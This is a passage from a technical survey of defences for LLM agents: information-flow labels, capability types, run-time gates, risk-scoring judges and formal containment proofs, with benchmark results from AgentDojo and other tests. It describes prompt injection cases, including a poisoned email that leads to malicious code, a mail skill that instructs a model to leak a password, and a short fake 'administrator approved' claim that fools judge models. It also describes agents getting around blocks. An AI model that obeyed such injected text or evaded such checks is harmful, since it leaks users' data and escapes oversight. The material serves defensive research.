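Labelling systems also differ in how much one label covers. A fine-grained system labels every value separately. A coarse-grained system keeps one label for a whole computation and raises it when the computation reads something more restricted. An agent with one label for its entire history is coarse-grained. A fine-grained system appears to allow more, because it can still use a trusted value after reading an untrusted one.

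Rajani and Garg showed in 2018 that fine-grained and coarse-grained type systems are equally expressive by translating programs from each kind of system into the other. Vassena and colleagues did the same in 2019 for systems that track labels at run time, with translations that preserve both the program's results and its security. Translating from fine to coarse requires a way to run part of a program separately and return its result with a label attached, so that the rest of the program keeps its old label. Some tasks that seem to need finer labels can therefore be done with coarse ones by splitting the program into more separate parts.

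These results do not conflict with Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem, which compares a run-time monitor with a checker that reads the whole program. Their limit for agents is that no translation can divide the single label on a model's reply, so the agent has to divide the conversation itself.

### A language for agents with separate conversations

In the LLMbda calculus, a small formal language that Garby, Gordon and Sands designed for agents, a program keeps a conversation with a model. It can send a prompt, receive a reply, and run the reply as code. Two further commands control what the model sees. "Clear" empties the conversation. "Fork" saves the conversation, runs some code that may add to it, and then restores the saved version.

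Every value and every conversation carries a label. A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent in it, and each reply runs under that label. So if an attacker's email causes the model to write malicious code, everything that code computes is labeled untrusted.

Suppose the office assistant needs the amount on an invoice. Its program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends the copy the email with a question about the amount, and returns the answer. The main conversation is unchanged and still trusted. The amount is labeled "untrusted", so the program may show it to the user, but passing it to a payment tool that requires trusted arguments will stop the run. This reproduces the dual-model pattern inside the language, and a programmer can choose other arrangements for other tasks.

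LLMbda tracks labels at run time, so Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem applies to designs like it. It stays sound by stopping any run that tries to add to a public conversation while branching on a secret. It stops the run even if both branches send the model the word "hello", in which case the conversation reveals nothing about the secret. Sending "hello" before the branch avoids the problem.

Because models choose their replies partly at random, the security theorem has to compare probabilities. Take two inputs that look the same to some observer. Let μ(*q*) be the probability that a run on the first input finishes with the observer seeing *q*, and let ν(*q*) be the same for the second input. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and the label checks stop others. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists for which

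μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for all *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

Garby and colleagues call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It requires μ and ν to be equal if every run finishes, but some leakage is possible otherwise. Suppose one secret leads to "yes" with probability 0.6, another leads to "no" with probability 0.6, and no other runs finish. Then ω would have to total at least 1.2, so the theorem rules this program out. If both probabilities are 0.5 instead, the condition holds, although an observer who sees "yes" can exclude the second secret. In general, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average probability that a run does not finish.

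To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any step as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see. A program run this way behaves identically on both inputs because it never uses the data that differs between them. It also finishes at least as often as it does when run normally. Its output probabilities therefore serve as ω.

Another version of the theorem, which covers endorsement, splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. It shows that secrets stay protected even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs and the program endorses them. This partly resolves the difficulty Volpano and colleagues saw in 1996, because endorsing an email cannot make a secret public, though the endorsed email may still cause a bad payment.

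Garby and colleagues checked all these proofs in Lean. The program that calls the model is also written in Lean, and a further theorem connects it to the mathematical definition, assuming that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities. The proofs treat tools and data sources as part of the program, but real mail servers and banks are outside it.

### What the restrictions cost in LLMbda

Small leaks through stopped runs can add up if an agent keeps retrying. CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker could learn one bit from whether the policy blocked each attempt. In LLMbda the loop is part of the program, and an error caused by untrusted data would make the next plan untrusted as well. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids this by testing and repairing its plan on made-up data and running it on the real data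 only once it works.

Randori was tested on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, with three attempts at each. The table shows how many of the 48 attempts succeeded when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |

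In three of the tasks, the agent must read a file and then take an action that requires trusted data. No planner can complete these tasks under this policy without endorsement, however good the model or the checker. Other failures occurred because the models had never seen LLMbda code and the language has no built-in way to recover from errors.

CaMeL's loss of 14 to 16 attempts is harder to interpret. Garby and colleagues say its rules make many tasks impossible, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The difference between the two systems therefore does not measure the quality of their checkers. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points because there were only 16 tasks. TypeGuard, a related system in Haskell, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that many tasks need information flows that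 no secure policy would allow.

Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. But in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data is generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 pairings really test the labels.

### Tracking permissions in Scala

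LLMbda follows data while a program runs, whereas TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), follows permissions through the program's text. These permissions are capabilities, which are values that let the code holding them do something, such as a file handle that allows writing. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3, and the compiler checks each one before it runs.

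The check relies on capture checking, an experimental Scala feature that records in a function's type which capabilities the function might use. A function that writes text to a file *f* has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list those capabilities. A function with an empty list is pure, so it can compute a result but cannot write a file or contact a server.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result stays in the wrapper. For example, the agent can compute the average salary from a secret file, but the compiler rejects a function that emails each salary, because the function's type shows that it uses the network. When the agent prints a wrapped value, it gets only asterisks, while the user sees the contents. The agent can also send wrapped text to a separate trusted model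 and get back a wrapped summary.

The compiler also limits how long code can keep a capability. TACIT grants file access for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any result that could carry that access out of the block. A "safe mode" forbids language features that could hide a capability from the type system.

Noninterference rules out some tasks, such as emailing an outsider only when a secret audit finds a problem. The compiler also rejects some programs that leak nothing. Suppose a function writes "started" to a public log and then computes the average salary from a secret file. The log entry is the same for every salary file, but the compiler rejects the function because it writes to the log. The agent can fix this by moving the log write out of the function and then computing the average with a pure function.

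A better type system can remove some of these restrictions. Scala's `Try` runs some code and stores either the result or the error. The stored error can interrupt the program later, so `Try` keeps the code's capability to raise errors but not, for example, its capability to access a file. Earlier capture checking had to treat `Try` as keeping either all of the code's capabilities, which is too strict, or none, which is unsound. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds types that select capabilities by kind, and proves in Lean that the extended core language is safe.

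TACIT's guarantee does not cover timing, and its type system does not constrain outside programs that the agent starts. An injected instruction can still lead the agent to misuse a capability it legitimately holds. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode as a whole still needs one.

One experiment compared task success between ordinary tool calls and typed Scala programs. It used airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, and the 300 real software problems in SWE-bench Lite.

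| Model and tasks | Tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

In the customer service tests, at most 8% of the programs needed another attempt, which shows that these models can write code that satisfies the compiler. But the tools in those tests return ordinary data, not data in the `Classified` wrapper, so the results measure the difficulty of writing typed Scala, not the difficulty of keeping secrets.

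In a separate test that did use secrets, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of confidential files, and ran 131 trials per model with injected instructions or openly malicious requests. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper did not reduce success on the legitimate tasks, which included summarising a secret incident report, but there were only 12 such tasks, and the researchers designed them for this test.

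The results on AgentDojo are less favourable. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the workspace tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks, against 81% and 69% for CaMeL. The two were close on banking, at 59% and 63%. The workspace gap is 28 points, although Odersky and colleagues describe the overall results as comparable. Compiler rejections, weaker planning or differences in the agents' instructions could all contribute to that gap, but the totals do not show how much each one matters.

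## What a run-time gate can enforce without blocking permitted actions

LLMbda and TACIT restrict the programs that an agent writes. Many agents write no programs and instead request one tool call after another, so operators often protect them with a gate. A gate has no access to calls that the agent has not yet proposed, which limits the policies it can enforce even if it judges each proposed call correctly.

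### Violations that show in time

A run is the sequence of tool calls that take effect. It may go on forever, and if the agent stops, the rest of the run contains no calls. A policy divides runs into permitted and forbidden ones. A gate is sound if the resulting run is permitted whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every permitted run through unchanged, allowing each call as soon as the agent proposes it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that allows everything is transparent and, for most policies, a gate that blocks everything is sound.

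Some policies allow both. Suppose the office assistant may not send mail after it has opened a confidential file. The gate remembers whether the assistant has opened such a file, and if so it blocks every later attempt to send mail. This works because each forbidden run contains a moment when the damage is done and nothing that follows can make the run acceptable. A policy with this feature is a safety property. More exactly, for every forbidden run *x* there is a number *n* such that

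every run that starts with the first *n* calls of *x* is forbidden.

Those first *n* calls are a bad prefix. Any other finite sequence of calls is a good prefix, because at least one permitted run starts with it.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that stops a program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately, based on what has happened so far, and must reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps. The rule about mail and confidential files, which is Schneider's example, is a safety property, and so are ordinary access rules.

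Monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule might say that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation shows as soon as the time is up, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Similarly, a gate cannot make the office assistant answer every client within a day, because blocking calls neither stops time nor produces replies.

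### Payments that need a later confirmation

Now suppose the assistant must eventually send the supplier a confirmation after every payment. This is not a safety property, because the confirmation may still come however long the supplier has waited. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this policy to show how irreversible tool calls limit what a gate can enforce.

When the assistant proposes a payment, it may go on to send the confirmation. That run would be permitted, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. But the assistant may instead stop after paying, and then a sound gate has to block the payment. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it cannot be both sound and transparent. This argument needs the fuller definition of soundness given above, under which the whole run must be permitted, because Ray's formal definition excludes only bad prefixes and this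 policy has none.

A monitor that can hold actions back avoids the problem. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced such monitors, called edit automata, in 2005. An edit automaton can suppress an action and insert it later. Here it queues the payment and every action the assistant proposes after it. It releases the whole queue, in the original order, only when the assistant proposes the confirmation.

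Edit automata can enforce every "renewal" property. Such a policy permits an endless run exactly when the run keeps returning to points where everything so far complies, as it does here after each confirmation. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some renewal properties are not safety properties, so edit automata can enforce strictly more policies than gates can.

Holding actions back creates a further problem for agents, because one call often depends on the result of the last. If the confirmation has to include the payment's receipt number, the agent cannot write it until the payment goes through, but the gate is holding the payment until the agent writes the confirmation. The queue helps only when the agent can do the later step without seeing the result of the earlier one.

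Some current systems hold actions back briefly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command on a temporary layer over the file system, intercepts its network requests, and then commits or discards the effects. It can therefore judge a script by what the script did, which may be hard to predict from its text. But it decides after each command, so it could not hold a payment until a later confirmation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks a call if a required earlier step is missing. If the policy requires a later step, the monitor checks for it only when the run ends, which is too late to stop a payment.

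### The exact class, and the price of leaving it

Ray's main theorem is that, for any policy that permits at least one run, a gate can be sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes.

One direction of the theorem is proved by constructing a gate that tracks the calls so far and blocks a call only if it would turn a good prefix into a bad one. This gate is sound because a run can break a safety property only through a bad prefix. It is transparent because a permitted run contains no bad prefix. Ray assumes that a blocked call has no outside effect and so cannot itself break the policy, which means the theorem does not cover deadlines.

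For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run whose calls up to any point are also the start of some permitted run. If the agent proposes the calls of this run in order, a transparent gate has to allow each one. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden run, so it is not sound. Random decisions do not help, because a transparent gate has to allow each call with probability 1. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one does not help either.

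The gate also has to recognise good prefixes. A sound and transparent gate allows every call that leads to a good prefix and blocks the first call that leads to a bad one, so anyone could use it to test whether a prefix is good. If no program can do this, no such gate exists.

An operator who needs a policy outside this class has to enforce a stricter one, which blocks some permitted actions. If the policy requires a confirmation after every payment, a sound gate has to block all payments, because the assistant could stop after any payment without confirming it. The assistant then cannot pay the printing company's invoice, even if its model would have sent the confirmation every time.

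Schneider considers a weaker rule for a similar case, in which a customer pays for a service. Under this rule, the provider may do nothing after the payment except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this because it is a safety property, but the provider may still stop and deliver nothing. The operator of the office assistant could instead have the payment tool send a standard confirmation itself. The policy would then always hold, so the gate would not need to enforce it, but the assistant could no longer make a payment without sending that message.

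### Safety properties that no program can check

Even a safety property can be impossible to enforce without blocking permitted actions. Suppose the assistant is forbidden to start any script that would run forever. The violation happens as soon as such a script starts, but no gate can determine for every script whether it will finish. The operator could allow only scripts that finish within 100 steps in a trial run, but this would also block many harmless scripts that take longer to finish.

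*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out which policies can be enforced by static checks, monitors and program rewriting. A static check examines a program before it runs and must return yes or no in finite time, so it can enforce exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide from the program's text. A monitor watches the program as it runs, so it can enforce other policies too. For example, no static check can determine for every program whether it will ever write to the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor only has to detect when the program is about to do so. Program rewriting changes the program before it runs.

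Waiting can also make a monitor act too late. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back by force. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy requires these announcements to be true. The monitor cannot in general determine at that point whether the program will use the resource again, because that is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the program does use it again, a second program may already be using it.

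Under earlier theory, this policy was enforceable because a monitor can eventually detect every violation. Hamlen and colleagues showed that eventual detection is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. They added the requirement that the monitor and the program together satisfy the policy. The same difficulty arises if an agent's gate has to judge a promise about the agent's future behaviour.

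### Policies that compare several runs

Noninterference, which requires public outputs to stay the same when secrets change, fails at an earlier point in Schneider's argument. Suppose a secret is either "yes" or "no". One program always posts "yes", and another posts the secret. When the secret is "yes", the two runs are identical, so the run alone doesn't show whether it came from the first program, which is safe, or the second, which is not.

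A rule that judges runs one at a time cannot express noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a broader kind of policy that can. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can accept or reject all of a program's possible runs together.

Blocking an action can leak information. Schneider observes that removing some of a program's possible runs never breaks a safety property but can break a rule about information flow. For example, suppose a program posts "yes" or "no" at random, whatever the secret is. If a gate blocks "no" whenever the secret is "yes", an outsider who sees "no" can infer the secret.

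Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter policy that implies noninterference. The ban on sending mail after opening a confidential file is one such policy, if the assistant can send information out only by mail. It also stops the assistant from telling a client that the user is running late, though the message has nothing to do with the file.

Tether uses a finer substitute but still blocks some harmless actions. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped every attack whose effects it could trace, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on harmless runs. These rates suggest that a stricter substitute need not interfere much with routine coding. But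 the results don't cover attacks that break no data-flow rule, or attacks that act through untraced services such as databases.

Program rewriting can sometimes enforce the original policy. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory containing a file whose existence is secret. An untrusted program satisfies the policy if it would behave the same way without the file. A monitor cannot check this by running the program twice, once with the file and once without, because equivalent runs can get out of step and the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for them to match. A rewriter can instead change the program so that its directory listings omit the file. It doesn't have to determine which kind of program it has, because programs that would have ignored the file behave as before and the others can no longer react to it. The equivalent for an agent is to control what the agent reads instead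 of checking what it does.

### Which rules an operator can analyse

Most limits that operators place on payments and mail are safety properties that a gate can track easily. Ray gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. It needs a trusted clock to determine the date.

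Before using a set of rules, an operator may want to check whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program. Each action carries out one instruction, and the rules reach a forbidden state exactly when the program halts. The gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to update the counters and check the current state.

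The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different recipients are independent. Once a total exceeds a cap of 1,000 euros, its exact size no longer matters, so a checking program can treat all higher totals alike. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because if the rules can block a payment to someone, they can do so in a run that involves only that recipient. Ray proves that the check then needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may still take a long time.

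This smaller language covers spending caps, quotas, required login before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. Small additions can make it undecidable again. For example, if a rule may compare two counters that only go up, the difference between them can act as a counter that goes down.

### When a model has to judge the call

A rule such as "never email personal data to an unapproved address" depends on what a text means, so the gate needs a judge, usually a language model. In Ray's setup, the judge gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls whose score reaches a threshold. This gate can make two kinds of mistake: a miss, which lets a violation through, and a false block, which stops a permitted call. Raising the threshold causes more misses but fewer false blocks.

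For a single call, the best possible trade-off follows from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let *I* be the information that the gate has about the call. The best rule blocks a call when the ratio

P(*I* | violation) / P(*I* | permitted)

is high enough, with a random choice if the ratio falls exactly on the threshold. Among all rules that use the same information and miss at most a given share of violations, this one has the fewest false blocks. Combining several judges cannot beat it unless they bring new information. If some information is equally likely for violations and permitted calls, no judge can separate those cases.

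Ray tested how much the source of an instruction matters, using 123 pairs built from AgentDojo tasks. Both members of a pair contain the same tool call and the same instruction, but the instruction comes from the user in one and from untrusted data in the other. A judge that sees only the call has to score both the same. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. Including the source makes a better rule possible, but a particular model may fail to use it.

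Small error rates also add up over a run. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the judge independently misses each with probability 1%, at least one gets through about 18% of the time.

An operator can use known violations to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target δ. For a single call and *n* example violations, Ray's method sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the examples' scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down. If *k* is 0, the gate blocks everything. Ray tried this with 23 judges on AgentDojo's task descriptions, setting the threshold with 18 of the 35 attacker goals in a later version of the benchmark. At a target of 5%, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so every judge's gate blocked everything. At 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted tasks.

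The method also assumes that future violations resemble the examples. An attacker can break that assumption by rewording a request. Adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, with the threshold fixed. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

### What happens after a block

An agent whose action is blocked usually tries something else. Ray proves that tests in which the gate blocks nothing cannot predict how well it will work, because they never show what the agent tries after a block.

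The proof uses two systems that each propose up to two calls. In both, the first call is a violation with probability *q*, and the judge's score gives no information about whether it is one. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the second call is still harmless in system A, but in system B it is a violation with probability *p*. Without a gate, the two systems behave identically.

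A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first call in both systems. In B, it has to block the second call too. The expected number of harmless calls it blocks is

1 − *q* in system A, and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) in system B.

If both probabilities are one half, B costs twice as much as A. The operator cannot tell which system they have from records of runs without blocking, however many they collect.

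Ray therefore ran an agent with a gate on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs per condition. The gate in the table used a 3B judge. Each pair of figures gives the result without the gate, then with it.

| Environment | Runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 8.3% → 0.0% | 38.2% → 37.5% | 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 23.8% → 2.9% | 21.9% → 16.2% | 60% |
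| Travel | 140 | 5.7% → 0.7% | 10.7% → 6.4% | 62% |
| Workspace | 560 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 26.4% → 16.3% | 85% |
| All | 949 | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% | 78% |

The gate stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking most calls. In the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded without the gate, so adding it lowered task completion by 10 percentage points without preventing any successful attacks. These tasks make up more than half of the runs, which lowers the overall attack rate. In the other three environments combined, the gate cut successful attacks from 11.6% to 1.0%. Task completion barely changed in the banking tasks, which shows that the share of blocked calls is a poor guide to lost usefulness.

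A 7B judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls. Task completion stayed close to its original level, at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, which was not a statistically significant reduction. Gemma-2-9B did no better at the thresholds Ray tried. On banking, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and lowered task completion from 41% to 33%, but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

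Ray also repeated the 389 runs outside the workspace environment and compared them pair by pair. With the 3B judge, the gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. With the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. Some of them may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks in these three environments also varied without a gate, from 45 in the first set of runs to 38 in the second.

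The agent in all these runs was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that completed only a quarter of the tasks even without a gate. A stronger agent might recover from a false block by finding a permitted way to finish the task. If it is following an injected instruction, the same skill might help it get around a correct block.

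## What can be decided about an agent, and what a bounded agent can compute

A gate evaluates each call as it arrives. An operator might prefer to check the whole agent once, before deployment, and then let it run freely. Two theorems about computation limit such checks, and some writers have concluded from them that nobody can guarantee the safety of a capable AI system.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

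The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *p* and checks whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. If *p* would stop, *D* runs forever, and otherwise *D* stops. When *D* is given its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

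A yes-or-no question like this, which no algorithm answers correctly in every case, is called undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable. If some programs have a certain input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

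### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these theorems to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. It defines containment as a procedure that lets a program *R* run on an input *D* if and only if the run would not harm people. Such a procedure needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that correctly predicts whether the run will be harmful.

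The proof that no correct Harm function exists takes any program *T* with an input *I* and builds a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. To extend the result to a superintelligent machine, the proof assumes that the machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can include any data. The paper accepts that approximate predictions remain possible, though their error rate, which may be very small, is never zero.

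*SoK*, a December 2025 survey of trust and authorization by Shi, Du and colleagues, gives a proof that no checker can determine, for every language-model agent, whether it will ever break a fixed set of permissions. An attacker could instruct an agent to simulate a program *M* on an input *w* and to call the forbidden tool DELETE_ROOT if and only if *M* halts. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts on a given input, which is known to be impossible. The proof assumes that agents can carry out any computation, an ability Shi and colleagues attribute to the agents' external memory and repeated tool use.

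The paper then extends the argument to checks made while the agent runs. Listing the files in a folder looks harmless but may be a step towards deleting them, so the paper argues that a checker would have to predict everything the agent does next. It also applies Rice's theorem to prompt-injection filters, because a perfect filter would have to determine whether a text makes the agent depart from its intended behaviour.

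### What the theorems leave open

Both proofs concern a checker that has to be right about every program. An operator needs to be right about only one agent, and can choose one that is easy to analyse. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

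Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider the restrictions too severe for a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that even a very capable system need not run arbitrary programs, because its designers can leave that ability out. This considerably weakens the 2021 argument, whose conclusion depends on a superintelligence being able to run arbitrary programs. Even so, large AI systems are not easy to predict, and CSER acknowledges that they may still have unintended consequences.

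In the survey's examples, a gate also makes prediction unnecessary. It can block every DELETE_ROOT call whether or not *M* halts, or let the agent list files and then block the deletion. Prediction matters only in cases like the payment that needs a later confirmation.

The argument from Rice's theorem about injection filters has a different weakness. A model's reply has a maximum length, so generating it always finishes, and a checker could run the model on a suspicious text and inspect the result. It is hard for a filter to establish what the user intended and to cover every situation in which the agent might later encounter the text, but these difficulties do not follow from Rice's theorem.

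### A question about access rights

An older result shows that the answer depends heavily on the system. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described access rights as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Each cell lists what that user may do with that file. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, users or files. They asked whether any sequence of commands can put a given right, such as permission to read, into a cell that lacked it.

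In general, this question is undecidable. The table can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each user stands for one cell of the tape, and commands lengthen the tape by creating new users. The right in question appears only if the machine halts.

The question becomes decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. A command that creates a user or a file then cannot also assign rights, so new users and files all start without rights, and one of each can replace the rest. Removing rights never helps leak the right, because commands check only for rights that are present. These two facts limit the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks the right, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length.

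Most systems create a file and make its creator the owner in a single step, which the restricted commands cannot do. An operator whose agent manages shared folders has to choose between the convenience of such combined steps and a complete answer about who may eventually gain access.

### Separating computation from effects

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes to avoid Rice's theorem by asking an easier question. In this design, the agent's code can compute anything but cannot send mail or write files itself. To act, it must produce a directive, a structured record of the requested effect and its parameters. A separate component checks the directive and either performs the effect or refuses. McCann works for Mashin, a company in this business.

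The component only has to determine whether the current directive has the required permission, which a simple algorithm can do. It does not have to determine whether the program will ever break the policy. McCann describes an agent that can send mail, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only its outgoing mail. This agent can still leak data through a web address, but under the proposed design the web request also has to pass the check.

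A check doesn't keep data in if its policy is too permissive. If the policy lets the agent open any web address, for example, the data still gets out. McCann acknowledges that the design will enforce even a bad policy, and that it governs only what the system does, not what a model says. The guarantee rests on 454 theorems that McCann checked in Rocq, a proof-checking program. Most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt to get this guarantee, because their code can act on the outside world directly.

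In a small speed test, actions took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. The checks therefore took almost no time, but the test did not measure how many useful tasks a strict policy would block.

### A proof that covers every model

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the language model as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. Dafny accepts the proof only if the policy holds whichever action the procedure returns, so the guarantee covers every possible model, including a malicious one.

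The policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and may take only a fixed number of steps. The proof compares a simple abstract machine that obeys the policy with a detailed model of the framework:

- The two machines start in matching states.
- For every step of the detailed model, the abstract machine can take a matching step in response to the same action.
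- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching detailed step.

By induction, the detailed model obeys the policy at every step of any sequence of actions. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python.

The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the world. It does not cover a direct Python call that bypasses the framework, or a bug in the operating system. It also does not cover content, so the agent can still send a lie through an approved mail tool. The guarantee weakens as the permitted actions become more general. If running any shell command is an approved action, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved action, regardless of what the command did.

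A proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs for two agents. In one version of the test, the models could see the source code of the second agent, which retrieves documents, and they wrote a specification that never recorded the actions one of the rules was about. The rule held only because there was nothing to check, but the specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

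Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine for every self-rewriting system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep an automatic safety certificate. The PocketFlow proof is a partial counterexample because it holds for every model, so the operator can retrain or replace the model without a new proof. It still requires that the agent be unable to rewrite the framework or the policy, which is a much smaller restriction than a ban on all change.

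### Auditing a tool before admitting it

Operators also check the tools and skills that agents download from others. A skill is a reusable package that may combine code with written instructions for the model. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two mail skills with identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One skill's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. An audit of the code gives the same result for both.

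The theorem applies to any audit that gives a safe skill and a leaking skill the same verdict. If a gate uses only that verdict to decide whether it can stop checking a skill's outgoing messages, the indistinguishability argument applies, and a sound gate has to keep checking both skills. Audits can still help, because a reviewer who reads the instructions may well notice the password, but an attacker can reword the instructions until a particular reviewer misses it.

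PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs, when the exact recipient and text are known. It looks for recorded paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe action, and it checks whether the user's request authorizes the action's effects. The formal guarantee covers only the data flows and effects that the system records, so PACE can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased.

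On AgentDojo, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from 48–100% to 0–8% across three models, and task completion fell by at most three percentage points. But these tests used a version without the full guarantee. It could restore a call that the path check had blocked if the other check approved it. In a separate test on a subset of AgentDojo cases, the path check alone cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the complete system reached 67.2%. Much of the system's usefulness therefore seems to come from restoring blocked calls, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much the fully guaranteed version would reduce task completion.

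### What a language of halting programs leaves out

An operator could avoid the halting problem by having the agent write programs in a language where every program stops. One way is to fix each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts. But no such language can express every computation that always stops, provided that software can recognise and run the language's valid programs.

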